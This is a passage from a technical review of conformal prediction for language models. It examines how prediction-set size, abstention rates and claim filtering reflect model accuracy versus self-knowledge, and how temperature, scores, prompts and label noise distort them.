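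The same calculation works for Gemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B. Their top answers are wrong on at least 28% of the reading questions with larger sets, compared with 15% to 18% of all reading questions. The calculation gives no result for Qwen-14B, which ranks first on this task. Qwen-14B's accuracy is 91.5%, so it reaches the target with its top answers alone. Its average set size would be 1.00 whether or not it could tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

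Comparing two models' self-knowledge by set size would require models with the same accuracy. The only close pair in the benchmark is Mixtral-8x7B, which combines several specialised networks, and Qwen-14B. Their average accuracies are 73.7% and 74.0%, and their average set sizes are 2.03 and 2.17. They resemble the pair in the atmosphere example, but less clearly, because they could differ in how often the right answer is among their top two or three, which also affects set size. The published tables give accuracy only for the top answer, so the rank-only baseline for these models is unknown.

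### Later benchmarks

Research on conformal prediction for language models has grown quickly since then. *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, by Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, reviews 106 studies and finds that the number of publications doubled from 2024 to 2025. Several newer studies rank models by set size, and most of these rankings are close to the rankings by accuracy.

Azad and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, testing models that take both images and text. For the 16 models whose probabilities were directly accessible, the rank correlation between higher overall accuracy and smaller overall set size is 0.96 with the probability score and 0.93 averaged over three scores. InternVL3-8B has the highest accuracy (56.8%) and the smallest sets (3.2 options with the probability score), while LLaVA-1.5-7B is last on both (32.4% and 4.7).

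Azad and colleagues base their conclusion about self-knowledge on this correlation, but higher accuracy alone could produce it. Their results do show the advantage of a measure that uses labelled answers, as set size does. By entropy, Gemma 3 4B looks much more certain than InternVL3-8B (0.18 against 0.61), although its accuracy is 15 points lower. Its prediction sets, however, are larger (4.4 options against 3.2). Across the 16 models, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy is only 0.61.

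The rankings by accuracy and by set size differ more on single tasks. On questions about medical images, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B is the most accurate model, at 63.8%, but with the probability score it has larger sets than InternVL3-8B, which is right on 49.9% (3.8 options against 3.5). A score based on the gap between the two highest probabilities reverses that order, with 3.7 options for Qwen and 4.4 for InternVL3. In visual mathematics, Gemma 3 12B ranks fifth by accuracy but has the largest sets of all, at 5.1 options, close to the random-score baseline of 5.4 for six options. The researchers added neutral options such as "I don't know" to some questions here too, so these cases may have the same cause as the reversals in the 2024 benchmark.

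Ashby and colleagues urge caution in comparing vision-language models with text-only ones. In the studies they reviewed, conformal methods exceeded the coverage target by more on average for vision-language models than for text-only models, which tends to make sets larger.

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) measured discrimination as well as set size. It tested two models with 7 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, which is multilingual, and Jais, which is adapted for Arabic. The results are for 90% coverage with the probability score, after an adjustment for overconfidence.

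| Model and language | Accuracy | Average set size | Share of options kept | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, English | 56.1% | 2.51 | 63% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5, Arabic | 43.0% | 3.26 | 78% | 0.65 |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 3.44 | 86% | 0.60 |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 3.68 | 89% | 0.58 |

Random scores would keep 90% of the options, so the sets for Jais in Arabic are barely informative. Accuracy, set size and AUROC all give the same order, so the study can't separate the effect of accuracy on set size from the effect of discrimination. Mariya also warns against reading much into the middle of the table, because a single calibration run could plausibly give overlapping averages of 3.06 to 3.43 options for Qwen2.5 in Arabic and 3.23 to 3.57 for Jais in English. Results in the two languages are not directly comparable either, because the questions come from different exams and some of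 the Arabic ones have five or six options.

The pattern within Qwen2.5 was the same as within InternLM-7B. When Qwen2.5's set contained a single option, that option was right on 87% of English questions and 78% of Arabic ones, far above the model's overall accuracy in either language.

Other medical studies also find that more accurate models tend to have smaller sets. *Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2025) reports smaller sets for its larger Llama models than for its Qwen2.5 models, and describes the Llama models as more accurate. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, larger sets go with lower accuracy for most models. The exceptions it names involve GPT-4.1, whose accuracy and set size both rose in some runs after the researchers added an option to abstain. This compares one model on two versions of a test, so it doesn't show a more accurate model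 having larger sets than a less accurate one on the same questions.

Results for free-form answers are less regular. In *COPU* (2025), Falcon-7B and Yi-6B have smaller sets than Llama-3-8B, which is usually the stronger model. *TECP* (2025) finds nearly the same set sizes for all its models. It draws ten answers per question and keeps about nine at α = 0.1 and about one at α = 0.9, roughly what random scores would produce.

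Some researchers apply the same idea to language models that grade other models' work, using interval width instead of set size because the grades are numbers. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares three such judges using nine conformal methods, and proposes treating a wide interval as a warning about the grade. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) shows why width alone is a poor way to rank the judges. The methods that reliably reached 90% coverage often gave intervals more than 3.8 points wide when grading summaries on a five-point scale, which excludes almost nothing. Another method had coverage of only 73% for one judge on a reasoning task, so a narrow interval there could simply miss the right grade.

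Measuring discrimination itself is a more direct test of whether accurate models have better self-knowledge. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) checked whether the 2024 findings on accuracy and scale hold for clinical questions, using ten open models and 1,810 questions from 11 specialties. One of their uncertainty measures, semantic entropy, uses ten sampled answers to each question and is high when the model's choice varies across them.

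With this measure, Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model in the study, had the highest AUROC, significantly above the runner-up, s1.1-32B (p = 0.03). Llama-3.2-3B was right on about 52% of questions in the six most common specialties, compared with about 85% for s1.1-32B. This ranking is more surprising because AUROC tends to favour models that are better at the task. Llama-3.2-3B was also among the worst-calibrated models.

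A ranking by set size would probably not put Llama-3.2-3B first. With the probability score and 90% coverage, the minimum average set size is 0.52 + 2 × 0.38 = 1.28 options for a model with 52% accuracy and 0.95 for one with 85%.

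## What changes set size when the model's knowledge does not

Average set size depends on the model, but also on the nonconformity score, the temperature, the coverage target, the wording of the prompt and the accuracy of the answer key. Changing any of these other factors can change the average while the model's weights stay the same, and some changes reverse which of two models has the smaller average.

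### The choice of score

In their main results, Ye and colleagues average the probability score and the adaptive score. The table shows them separately for the four most accurate models and the two least accurate, again averaged over the five tasks.

| Model | Probability score | Adaptive score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 1.64 | 2.70 |
| Yi-6B | 1.98 | 2.74 |
| Gemma-7B | 2.07 | 2.68 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.14 | 2.71 |
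| MPT-7B | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| Falcon-7B | 3.75 | 3.74 |

The set sizes of the four strongest models differ by up to 0.50 options with the probability score, but by only 0.06 with the adaptive score, which also moves Gemma-7B ahead of Qwen-14B. The set sizes of the two weakest models hardly change. Strong models produce more of the very confident right answers that raise the adaptive threshold.

Ye and colleagues used the plain version of the adaptive score, which counts all of the candidate's own probability rather than a random fraction of it. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, explain that the random fraction is used to make coverage exactly 1 − α. If no scores are tied, the usual upper limit on coverage also applies to the plain version, so it does not always cover too much.

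Experiments bear this out. Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *A Conformal Prediction Score that is Robust to Label Noise*, ran both versions on four collections of medical images with a target of 90%. The plain version covered between 90.0% and 90.2%, and the randomised version between 90.7% and 93.3%. When the plain version does cover too much, the cause is usually one of these:

- **Refilled sets.** Putting the top answer back into empty sets adds coverage, as in the 2024 benchmark.
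- **A different stopping rule.** Some researchers add options until their total probability reaches the threshold, and keep the option that crosses it. In the atmosphere example, with a threshold of 0.93, the second model's totals are 0.42, 0.70, 0.92 and 1.00. The standard rule keeps three options and this one keeps all four.
- **Ties at 1.** The lowest-ranked option always has a plain adaptive score of 1. If the right answer ranks last on more than 10% of questions, the threshold for 90% coverage is 1 and every set contains every option. Rounding very confident probabilities up to 1 has the same effect.

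Ye and colleagues describe the standard stopping rule, which leaves refilling as the likeliest cause of the excess coverage in their results.

The random fraction has a much larger effect on size. In Penso and Goldberger's results, it reduced the average set from 3.47 labels to 2.35 for images of kidney cells, and from 4.07 to 1.67 for abdominal scans. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.999 on almost every question. The plain threshold is 0.999, and a rare harder question with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02 gets three options. With the random fraction, the scores of right answers spread evenly between 0 and 0.999, so the threshold falls to about 0.90 and the harder question almost always gets two options, but about one easy question in ten gets an empty set by chance.

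### Temperature

A model computes a raw number, or logit, for each option and converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature is a number *T* that divides the logits before this conversion. It changes the probability *p* of each option to

*p*^(1/*T*) / (sum of the same power over all options)

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. The order of the options within each question stays the same, and so does accuracy, but the ranking of options from different questions against each other can change.

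Suppose a model gives the options of one question probabilities of 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01, and those of another 0.45, 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18. The first question's runner-up, at 0.48, ranks above the second question's top option, at 0.45. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and then rescales them to sum to 1. The runner-up stays at 0.48, but the second question's top option rises to 0.67 and overtakes it. This can't happen when every question has only two options, because an option's new probability then depends only on its old one, and a higher old probability always gives a higher new one. The probability score therefore gives the same sets for such questions at any temperature.

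With more options, the probability score still changes little in practice, but the adaptive score can change a lot. In *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, Dabah and Tirer (2024) chose the temperature that best calibrated each of six image classifiers. All six were overconfident, so these temperatures were above 1. The table gives average set sizes for three of the classifiers at 90% coverage, using the randomised adaptive score.

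| Images | Temperature | Probability score, before and after | Adaptive score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 1.52 | 1.62, 1.57 | 5.31, 9.14 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 1.23 | 1.95, 1.92 | 6.34, 11.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 1.76 | 0.91, 0.91 | 1.04, 1.13 |

Flattening moves probability from the top labels to the rest. Dabah and Tirer prove that this lowers the adaptive threshold, which on its own would shrink the sets. But it also lowers the running totals, and on typical images, where one label dominates, they tend to fall by more than the threshold does, so the set needs more labels to reach it. The proof that the totals fall further covers only small changes around a given set of probabilities, so it explains the usual pattern without guaranteeing it. In one CIFAR-100 experiment, about a third of the images got larger sets, half kept sets of the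 same size, and a small minority got smaller ones.

Sharpening the probabilities makes adaptive sets smaller. Xi and colleagues tuned the temperature to shrink these sets, and for one ImageNet classifier the average size fell from 14.6 labels to 2.3 at the same 90% coverage, although the classifier had learned nothing new. Sharpening too far eventually makes the sets grow again, because the computer rounds the smallest probabilities to zero. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*, a 2025 paper on aerial photographs, also finds that adaptive sets grow when the adjustment flattens the probabilities and shrink when it sharpens them.

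Better calibration can make a model look more uncertain by enlarging its prediction sets. On CIFAR-100, Xi and colleagues adjusted a classifier's temperature, which reduced its average calibration error from 8.8% to 3.6% but increased its adaptive sets from an average of 4.9 labels to 6.7.

The effect is smaller with fewer options, because fewer unlikely options can enter the set. When Xi and colleagues tuned the temperature of BERT, an older language model that they used to sort news stories into four topics, its adaptive sets shrank only from 2.11 to 1.89 topics on average. Ye and colleagues varied the temperature of InternLM-7B from 0.2 to 10 on their six-option questions and found that set size stayed fairly stable, while uncertainty measured by entropy changed greatly.

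The effects are much larger when the options are all the words and word fragments a model could produce next. Kotla and Kotla (2025) report in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* that lowering the temperature of Gemma-2B from 1.0 to 0.1 cut the average set from 142 items to 4.3. However, coverage fell to 72.3% at a temperature of 0.05. Correct recalibration at each temperature should have kept it near 90%, so the reported sizes are weak evidence.

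### The coverage target

Changing the coverage target can reverse which of two models has the smaller average set, even if neither has any self-knowledge. For example, a hypothetical model E ranks the right answer first on 70% of four-option questions and second on the other 30%. It always gives its options probabilities of 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0. Model F ranks the right answer first on 85% of questions, and on the rest the answer is equally likely to be any of the other three options. It always gives 0.85 to its first choice and 0.05 to each other option. With the probability score and exact coverage, their average set sizes are as follows.

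| Coverage target | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| 88% | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 90% | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 95% | 1.83 | 3.00 |

F does better at low targets because its first choice is usually right, while E does better at high targets because its second choice is always right when its first is wrong. Both models have an AUROC of 0.5, so neither ranking reflects self-knowledge.

Ye and colleagues varied α from 0.05 to 0.3 for three Llama-2 models and found that their order never changed. This was an easy test, because the models have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and average accuracies of 47%, 60% and 72%. Models of similar accuracy would be more likely to swap places.

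The tester must also decide which questions share a threshold. In Ye and colleagues' main results, each task has its own. When they merged the five tasks under one threshold, average set size rose from 1.93 to 2.18 for Yi-34B and from 2.06 to 2.10 for Qwen-72B, which reversed their order. Yi-34B also had higher coverage in the merged test (94.5% against 92.3%), which may explain part of the gap.

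### Prompts and sampled probabilities

Ye and colleagues tried three wordings of the prompt on the summarisation task. The table shows accuracy and average set size with the probability score for two models that perform about equally well.

| Prompt | Llama-2-70B | DeepSeek-67B |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 56.7%, 2.08 | 55.6%, 2.10 |
| With a general instruction | 56.2%, 2.21 | 56.7%, 2.03 |
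| With an instruction for the task | 59.4%, 2.18 | 56.3%, 2.18 |

The models are practically level with the first and third prompts, but DeepSeek-67B is clearly ahead with the second. Llama-2-70B also has its smallest sets with a prompt that doesn't give its best accuracy. Removing the worked examples from the prompt increased Llama-2-70B's average set size across the five tasks from 2.16 to 2.72 and lowered its accuracy from 72% to 64%. For Yi-34B, removing them lowered accuracy by about one point but slightly reduced the average set size, from 1.93 to 1.88.

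Rewording a prompt can change the prediction set even when the meaning stays the same. Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models*, illustrate this with two candidates whose scores vary between runs. One averages 1 and varies little, while the other averages 0 and varies enormously. The second candidate still scores higher almost half the time, so a single run can put it in the set. Averaging over several wordings reduces this risk, but Zeng and colleagues argue that it also discards the variation in scores, which is useful because highly variable candidates deserve less trust. Their method ranks such candidates lower.

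Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) do average over rewordings in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, using the same five tasks and two medical ones. Their sets were up to two to four times smaller than those from the models' raw probabilities. Most of that reduction came from a small classifier trained on the models' hidden layers, while the rewordings mainly made the sets more stable. They also note that rewording only the test questions can break exchangeability, in which case the usual coverage guarantee needs a further assumption about how the rewordings arise.

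Ye and colleagues had to estimate the probabilities of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from sampled answers. To check this method, they tried it on Qwen-72B, whose probabilities are available directly. On the exam questions, the average set had 2.33 options with the direct probabilities and 2.43 with estimates from 50 samples. Sampling also lowered accuracy from 73.6% to 70.3% and, despite the larger sets, coverage from 93.3% to 90.5%.

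One reason is that 50 samples estimate the probabilities of unlikely options only coarsely. An option with a true probability of 1% has about a 60% chance of never appearing, in which case it is tied with options the model would almost never choose. The difference of 0.10 options is small compared with the gap between GPT-4 (1.65) and GPT-3.5 (3.05), but it is larger than several of the gaps between neighbouring open models.

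### Errors in the answer key

If the answer key is wrong on some calibration questions, the threshold depends partly on how badly the model scores wrong answers. Suppose 5% of the key is wrong and the model gives those wrong answers very poor scores. To cover 90% of the key, the sets must contain the right answer on 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%, of the other questions. The sets are therefore larger than they need to be to cover 90% of the right answers.

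Einbinder, Bates and colleagues found an effect of about this size in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (2022). They calibrated an image classifier with one person's labels, which differed from the majority vote of about 50 people on roughly 5% of images. Coverage of the majority labels rose from 90% to about 93%, and the sets grew. Penso and Goldberger replaced 20% of the labels of their kidney-cell images with random ones. With the plain adaptive score, the average set grew from 3.47 labels to 5.14, and coverage of the true labels reached 97.6%.

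Some kinds of error do not enlarge the sets. Einbinder and colleagues found in simulations that relabelling the rarest class as the most common one lowered coverage. They also prove that any kind of error lowers coverage for at least one score.

A benchmark can easily miss this problem. If the calibration and test questions are graded with the same faulty answer key, measured coverage stays at 90% even though the sets are too large, because the test answers contain the same kinds of error as the calibration answers.

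### Does instruction tuning make models less certain?

Ye and colleagues compared base models with versions that had been instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow requests, and concluded that tuning tends to increase uncertainty. With prompts in a chat format, all three tuned Llama-2 models were less accurate than their base models and had larger prediction sets. With the same prompts as the base models, the tuned 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions were more accurate but still had larger sets. The Falcon models showed a similar pattern. The tuned Yi models were less accurate and had larger sets, but the larger of the two tuned DeepSeek models did not have larger sets than its base model when the prompts were the same.

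A tuned model can produce larger sets without spreading its probability more widely. Model A, described earlier, knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest. Tuning might make it more confident in two ways, both of which leave its accuracy at 70%.

| Version | Probability of its pick when it knows | Probability of its pick when it guesses | Average entropy | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
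| Before tuning | 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 bits | 1.8 |
| Uniformly confident | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.24 bits | 3.0 |
| Confident, but less so on guesses | 0.9999 | 0.97 | 0.10 bits | 1.8 |

(The other options share the remaining probability equally, α is 0.1 and the score is the probability score.)

Entropy falls in both tuned versions, so both look more certain than the original. The uniformly confident version has much larger sets because its probabilities no longer separate known answers from guesses. The other tuned version is the most confident, but its sets are no larger than the original's because a small difference in confidence is enough to keep the questions in the same order. In this example, overconfidence therefore enlarges the sets only when the probabilities also stop separating known answers from guesses.

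Ye and colleagues give a related explanation in their temperature experiment, saying that conformal prediction penalises an overconfident model with large sets. They do not apply this explanation to their finding on instruction tuning. Their comparison also averages the two scores, and the plain adaptive score can respond to confidence differently from the other score.

Later studies support the view that tuned models are more confident. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three base models with their tuned versions on three collections of multiple-choice questions. The tuned version had lower entropy in all nine comparisons. The MMLU results are below, with entropy scaled so that 1 means every option is equally probable.

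| Model | Accuracy, base and tuned | Entropy, base and tuned | Calibration error, base and tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8%, 71.7% | 0.43, 0.13 | 4.4%, 21.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.6%, 59.7% | 0.68, 0.33 | 1.2%, 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1%, 68.4% | 0.61, 0.46 | 0.5%, 5.9% |

The figures for Qwen2.5-7B show how tuning could raise a conformal threshold. If the tuned model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 93%, the sum of its accuracy (71.7%) and its calibration error (21.3%). Even if it was 100% confident in every right answer, its confidence in wrong answers must have averaged at least 75%. The right answers to the questions it got wrong would then have had an average probability of at most 25%, and these low probabilities push the threshold up.

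*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) reports the same change in an older pair of models, Pythia and its tuned version Dolly. With tuning, entropy fell from 1.32 to 0.92 (random guessing gives 1.39), and calibration error rose from 0.13 to 0.36. Other evidence suggests that tuning does not reduce the information a model has about its own reliability. In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025), signals inside the tuned Llama-3.1-8B were better predictors of whether its answers were right than the same kind of signals in the base model.

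None of these later studies measured set size, and most of the models differ from those of 2024. To settle the matter, researchers would need entropy, AUROC, top-k accuracy and set size for the same pairs of models, with identical prompts and a separate result for each score. Lower entropy and a lower AUROC, with top-k accuracy unchanged, would show that tuning had made the models more confident and less able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Higher entropy would support the original conclusion. Dropping the "I don't know" option would also help, since tuning may raise the probability a model gives it, which alone can enlarge the sets. For now, the evidence favours overconfidence but doesn't show that it caused the larger sets.

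### When accuracy exceeds the target

Average set size stops being informative once a model's accuracy is above 1 − α, because its top answers alone can then reach the coverage target. This is called saturation. Model D had an accuracy of 95%, and self-knowledge could change its average set size by only 0.05 options. Refilling its empty sets would remove that difference.

In Dabah and Tirer's CIFAR-10 results, for example, two classifiers with accuracies of 94.6% and 95.3% both had an average set size of 0.91. Changing the temperature had almost no effect on either classifier, because it can change whether a set covers the right answer only when the top answer is wrong.

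With a looser coverage target, models saturate at lower accuracy. *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control* (2025) recommends an α of about 0.4 to balance errors against set size, but at that level any model with more than 60% accuracy is saturated. At the more usual α of 0.1, the limit is 90%, and GPT-4 was still below it in the 2024 benchmark, with 82% accuracy on the exam questions. Leading models have since passed 90% on MMLU, so their average set sizes on that test can reveal very little.

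A stricter target helps only if the answer key is accurate enough. Suppose a perfect model takes a four-option test with α = 0.01, and 3% of the key is wrong. The right answers match the key on 97% of questions, so to reach 99% coverage, the sets must also include two thirds of the key's wrong answers. If the model treats all wrong options alike, it has to include two of the three on every question, along with the right answer. Its average set size is then 3, compared with 0.99 if the key were correct. Harder questions are a safer remedy, provided that experts have checked the answers.

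### Models that reason before answering

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which changes what the probabilities of the options mean. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to option B in 70% of attempts and to option C in the other 30%, and the model then gives that option a probability of 0.99. A tester who reads the probabilities after one attempt will see 0.99 for either B or C, and can't tell from that figure how often the model would have reached the other answer.

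The model's overall probability for B is the average over all the chains of reasoning it might write, which is about 0.70. Estimating it takes many attempts per question, each of which requires a full chain of reasoning. Even with 50 attempts, the standard error is about 6 percentage points. Sampling is also the usual fallback when a company's interface hides a model's probabilities. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites a method by Su and colleagues that builds nonconformity scores from sampled answers for such models. Set sizes based on one chain of reasoning, on 50 chains and on an immediate answer reflect three different distributions, even for the same model.

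## Abstention rates and the share of claims kept

Most questions people ask language models are open-ended, so there is no list of options to count. Researchers instead measure efficiency by how often a system declines to answer, or by how much of a longer answer is left after the system deletes doubtful claims. Both measures come with a guarantee that holds whether the scores are good or bad, so, like set size, they can be used to argue that a model has self-knowledge. The main weakness is also the same, in that a more accurate model does better on them even if it has no self-knowledge.

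### Declining to answer

An early conformal method for abstention comes from Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*. Their system gives an answer if its confidence score reaches a threshold and otherwise says that it doesn't know. The threshold is the lowest one for which

(wrong answers given on the calibration questions + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

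With 499 calibration questions and α = 0.1, this allows up to 49 wrong answers. The added 1 accounts for the possibility that the system gets the test question wrong.

The proof is close to the one for coverage. If we also knew the right answer to the test question, we could choose the lowest threshold at which at most a share α of all *n* + 1 questions got a wrong answer. The test question is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, so its probability of getting a wrong answer at that threshold is at most α. The real threshold is at least as strict, because we choose it as if the test question got a wrong answer, so the limit holds there too.

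This limits the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, but not the share of the system's answers that are wrong. A system that declines every question meets the limit trivially. The abstention rate then measures the share of questions the system has to decline to stay within the limit.

Let *e* be the error rate when the system answers everything, and suppose *e* > α. With a perfect score, the system would decline only wrong answers, so the abstention rate would be *e* − α. With random scores, it would decline right and wrong answers at the same rate, so it could answer only a share α/*e* of the questions. Here are the four hypothetical models from earlier, with α = 0.1 and ties again broken at random. Model A is more confident in every answer it knows than in any guess, C is more confident in every guess than in any answer it knows, and B and D each give all their answers the same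 confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Average set size | Abstention rate | Abstention rate with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1.8 | 27% | 67% |
| B | 70% | 3.0 | 67% | 67% |
| C | 70% | 3.6 | 87% | 67% |
| D | 95% | 0.95 | 0% | 0% |

Model A answers the 60% of questions it knows and a third of the others. Three in four of its guesses are wrong, so these extra answers bring its wrong answers up to the 10% limit. Model D never declines, because its error rate is already below the limit. The abstention rate therefore ranks the models in the same order as set size, and it has the same flaw of placing D ahead of A because D's error rate is low.

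One advantage of the abstention rate is that it depends only on the model's top answer, so knowledge about the runners-up doesn't affect the comparison. The ranking of models E and F by set size, which also had no self-knowledge, reversed as the coverage target rose because E had the better second choices. F abstains less often than E at every α below 0.3 because its error rate is 15% and E's is 30%, though neither does better than it would with random scores.

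### Results for two scores

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested Google's Gemini Pro on 1,000 TriviaQA questions and 4,000 questions from Temporal Sequences, which asks when a person could have visited a place, given where others saw them during the day. One score was the log-probability of the answer. The other, the expected match count, used ten more sampled answers. The model assigned a probability to each possible number of these that agreed with the first answer, and the score was the average number weighted by those probabilities. The table below shows the results with the largest calibration sets. Its last column is calculated from the two before it.

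| Questions and α | Score | Abstention rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Wrong answers, share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 0.1 | Expected match count | 11.7% | 8.2% | 9.3% |
| Temporal Sequences, 0.1 | Log-probability | 21.9% | 8.4% | 10.8% |
| Temporal Sequences, 0.05 | Expected match count | 33.1% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Temporal Sequences, 0.05 | Log-probability | 61.4% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
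| TriviaQA, 0.1 | Expected match count | 65.3% | 7.1% | 20.5% |
| TriviaQA, 0.1 | Log-probability | 54.4% | 6.2% | 13.6% |

On Temporal Sequences, about 12% of answers were wrong when the system answered almost every question. The expected match count was clearly the better score there. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues attribute this to the length of the answers. A long answer has a low probability whether or not it is right, because each added word lowers its probability.

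On TriviaQA, about 20% of the answers were wrong without abstention. With the expected match count and α = 0.1, the system declined two thirds of the questions, but the remaining answers were wrong just as often as before, so it stayed within its limit only by answering fewer questions. At α = 0.2, declining 11.5% of the questions with the same score lowered the error rate among the remaining answers to about 16%. The score could identify some doubtful answers, but it couldn't separate right from wrong among the highest-scoring ones.

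A simpler version of the score, which counts how many of ten samples match the answer, led to abstention on every TriviaQA question at α = 0.1. For about 10% of the questions or more, the answer was wrong but matched all ten samples, so no usable threshold was strict enough.

### Fixing the abstention rate in advance

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the user choose what share of questions the system should answer. The method ranks the calibration questions by uncertainty and sets the threshold at the matching place in that ranking. If no scores tie, the share answered exceeds the target by at most 1/(*n* + 1), for the same reason that coverage does.

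In this design the abstention rate is as uninformative as coverage, since a score of pure noise would meet the same target. The quality of the score appears instead in how often the given answers are right. Xu and colleagues argue that this is also what users need to know, because they can see for themselves whether the system has answered. By Bayes' rule,

share right among answers given = accuracy × (share of right answers kept)/(share of questions answered)

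They turn this into a lower bound by estimating each term from the calibration questions. Their proof treats accuracy on those questions as the model's true accuracy, so the bound is only approximate when there are few calibration questions.

The main experiment compared nine uncertainty scores on answers from Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, a small open model from Google, to questions from six collections covering facts, science, mathematics and common sense. The best score combined the model's word probabilities with measurements of how its internal representations change from layer to layer, and had to be trained on answers already marked right or wrong. With this score, an average of 75.0% of the answers the model gave were right. The score's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 across the collections, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for perplexity.

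All nine scores judged answers from the same model, so differences in accuracy can't explain why one score beat another, as they could in a comparison of different models. If each of the four hypothetical models answered 60% of the questions, A would be right on all of its answers, D on 95%, B on 70% and C on 50%. Dividing each figure by the model's overall accuracy gives 1.43 for A, 1 for both B and D, and 0.71 for C. As the formula above shows, the result is the share of right answers the model keeps divided by the share of all answers it keeps.

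### More than one answer as a reason to decline

A model can also use the size of its prediction set to decide when to abstain, answering when the set contains one option and declining when it contains several. As before, at most a share α of all questions can get a wrong answer, because a set whose only option is wrong has missed the right one.

If no sets are empty, the abstention rate is the share of sets with more than one label. Vovk and colleagues call this share the M criterion, for "multiple". Using the true probabilities as scores gives the smallest average set size, but doesn't always give the fewest sets with more than one label.

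The paper's example has three labels with true probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on every question, and α = 0.2. A score that follows these probabilities always leaves out the least probable label, so every set contains the other two. The alternative score treats the two less probable labels as tied, so either both enter the set or neither does, at random. Leaving both out on 40% of questions misses the right answer on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of all questions, which is exactly the rate α permits.

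| Score | Prediction sets | Coverage | Average size | More than one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | Always the 0.3 and 0.5 labels | 80% | 2.0 | 100% |
| Lesser labels tied | The 0.5 label on 40% of questions, all three on 60% | 80% | 2.2 | 60% |

The second score does worse on average set size but much better on the M criterion, which counts sets with more than one label. Adding a third label to a set that already has two doesn't change that count, so a score does better on this criterion by making some sets as small as possible and putting every label in the others.

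The general theorem follows the same logic. The optimal scores for the M criterion ignore all differences among the less probable labels of a question. They give one-label sets to the questions whose top label is most probable, and sets of every label to the rest. Such a system either answers or abstains, and its larger sets give the user no information about the answer. Vovk and colleagues say the criterion has the disadvantage of encouraging this "strategic behaviour". With only two labels, there are no such differences to ignore, so the conflict disappears.

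A high share of multiple sets is therefore poor evidence that a model's probabilities are wrong. In the example, the system declines every question when it uses the true probabilities, whereas with the coarser score it answers 40% of them and is wrong half the time. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

The example also shows that prediction sets are an inefficient way to decide when to abstain. With the true probabilities, all the permitted misses fall on questions that the system declines anyway, so they use up the error allowance without producing any answers. Setting a threshold on confidence in the top answer, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

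Benchmarks that put the top answer back into empty sets have a milder version of the problem. Their average set size is one plus the average number of options beyond the first, and Vovk and colleagues prove that the true probabilities don't always minimise that average either.

### Deleting doubtful claims

A biography or a worked solution can be partly right, so declining the whole answer would lose a lot of correct information. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, delete individual claims instead:

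1. The model writes an answer, and a program splits it into separate claims.
2. A scoring rule gives each claim a number. Here higher means more likely to be true, the opposite of a nonconformity score.
3. For each of *n* calibration answers, people mark the claims as true or false and record the highest score of any false claim. An answer with no false claims gets minus infinity.
4. The threshold is the number in place ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ when these *n* numbers are in order from smallest to largest.
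5. The program deletes every claim in a new answer that scores at or below the threshold, and joins the rest into a text.

Filtering removes every false claim from the new answer exactly when the highest-scoring false claim is at or below the threshold. The number recorded in step 3 therefore replaces the right answer's nonconformity score in the proof of coverage, which is otherwise unchanged. At α = 0.1, at least 90% of filtered answers contain only true claims, whatever the scoring rule.

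The rule determines how much text is kept. Suppose every answer has ten claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being true. Before filtering, only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of answers are entirely true. If the scores are random and each claim is kept with probability *r*, the chance that a claim is both false and kept is 0.1*r*, so the filtered answer has no errors with probability (1 − 0.1*r*)¹⁰. For this probability to be 90%, *r* must be about 0.105, which means keeping about one claim in ten. A perfect score would keep all the true claims, an average of nine per answer.

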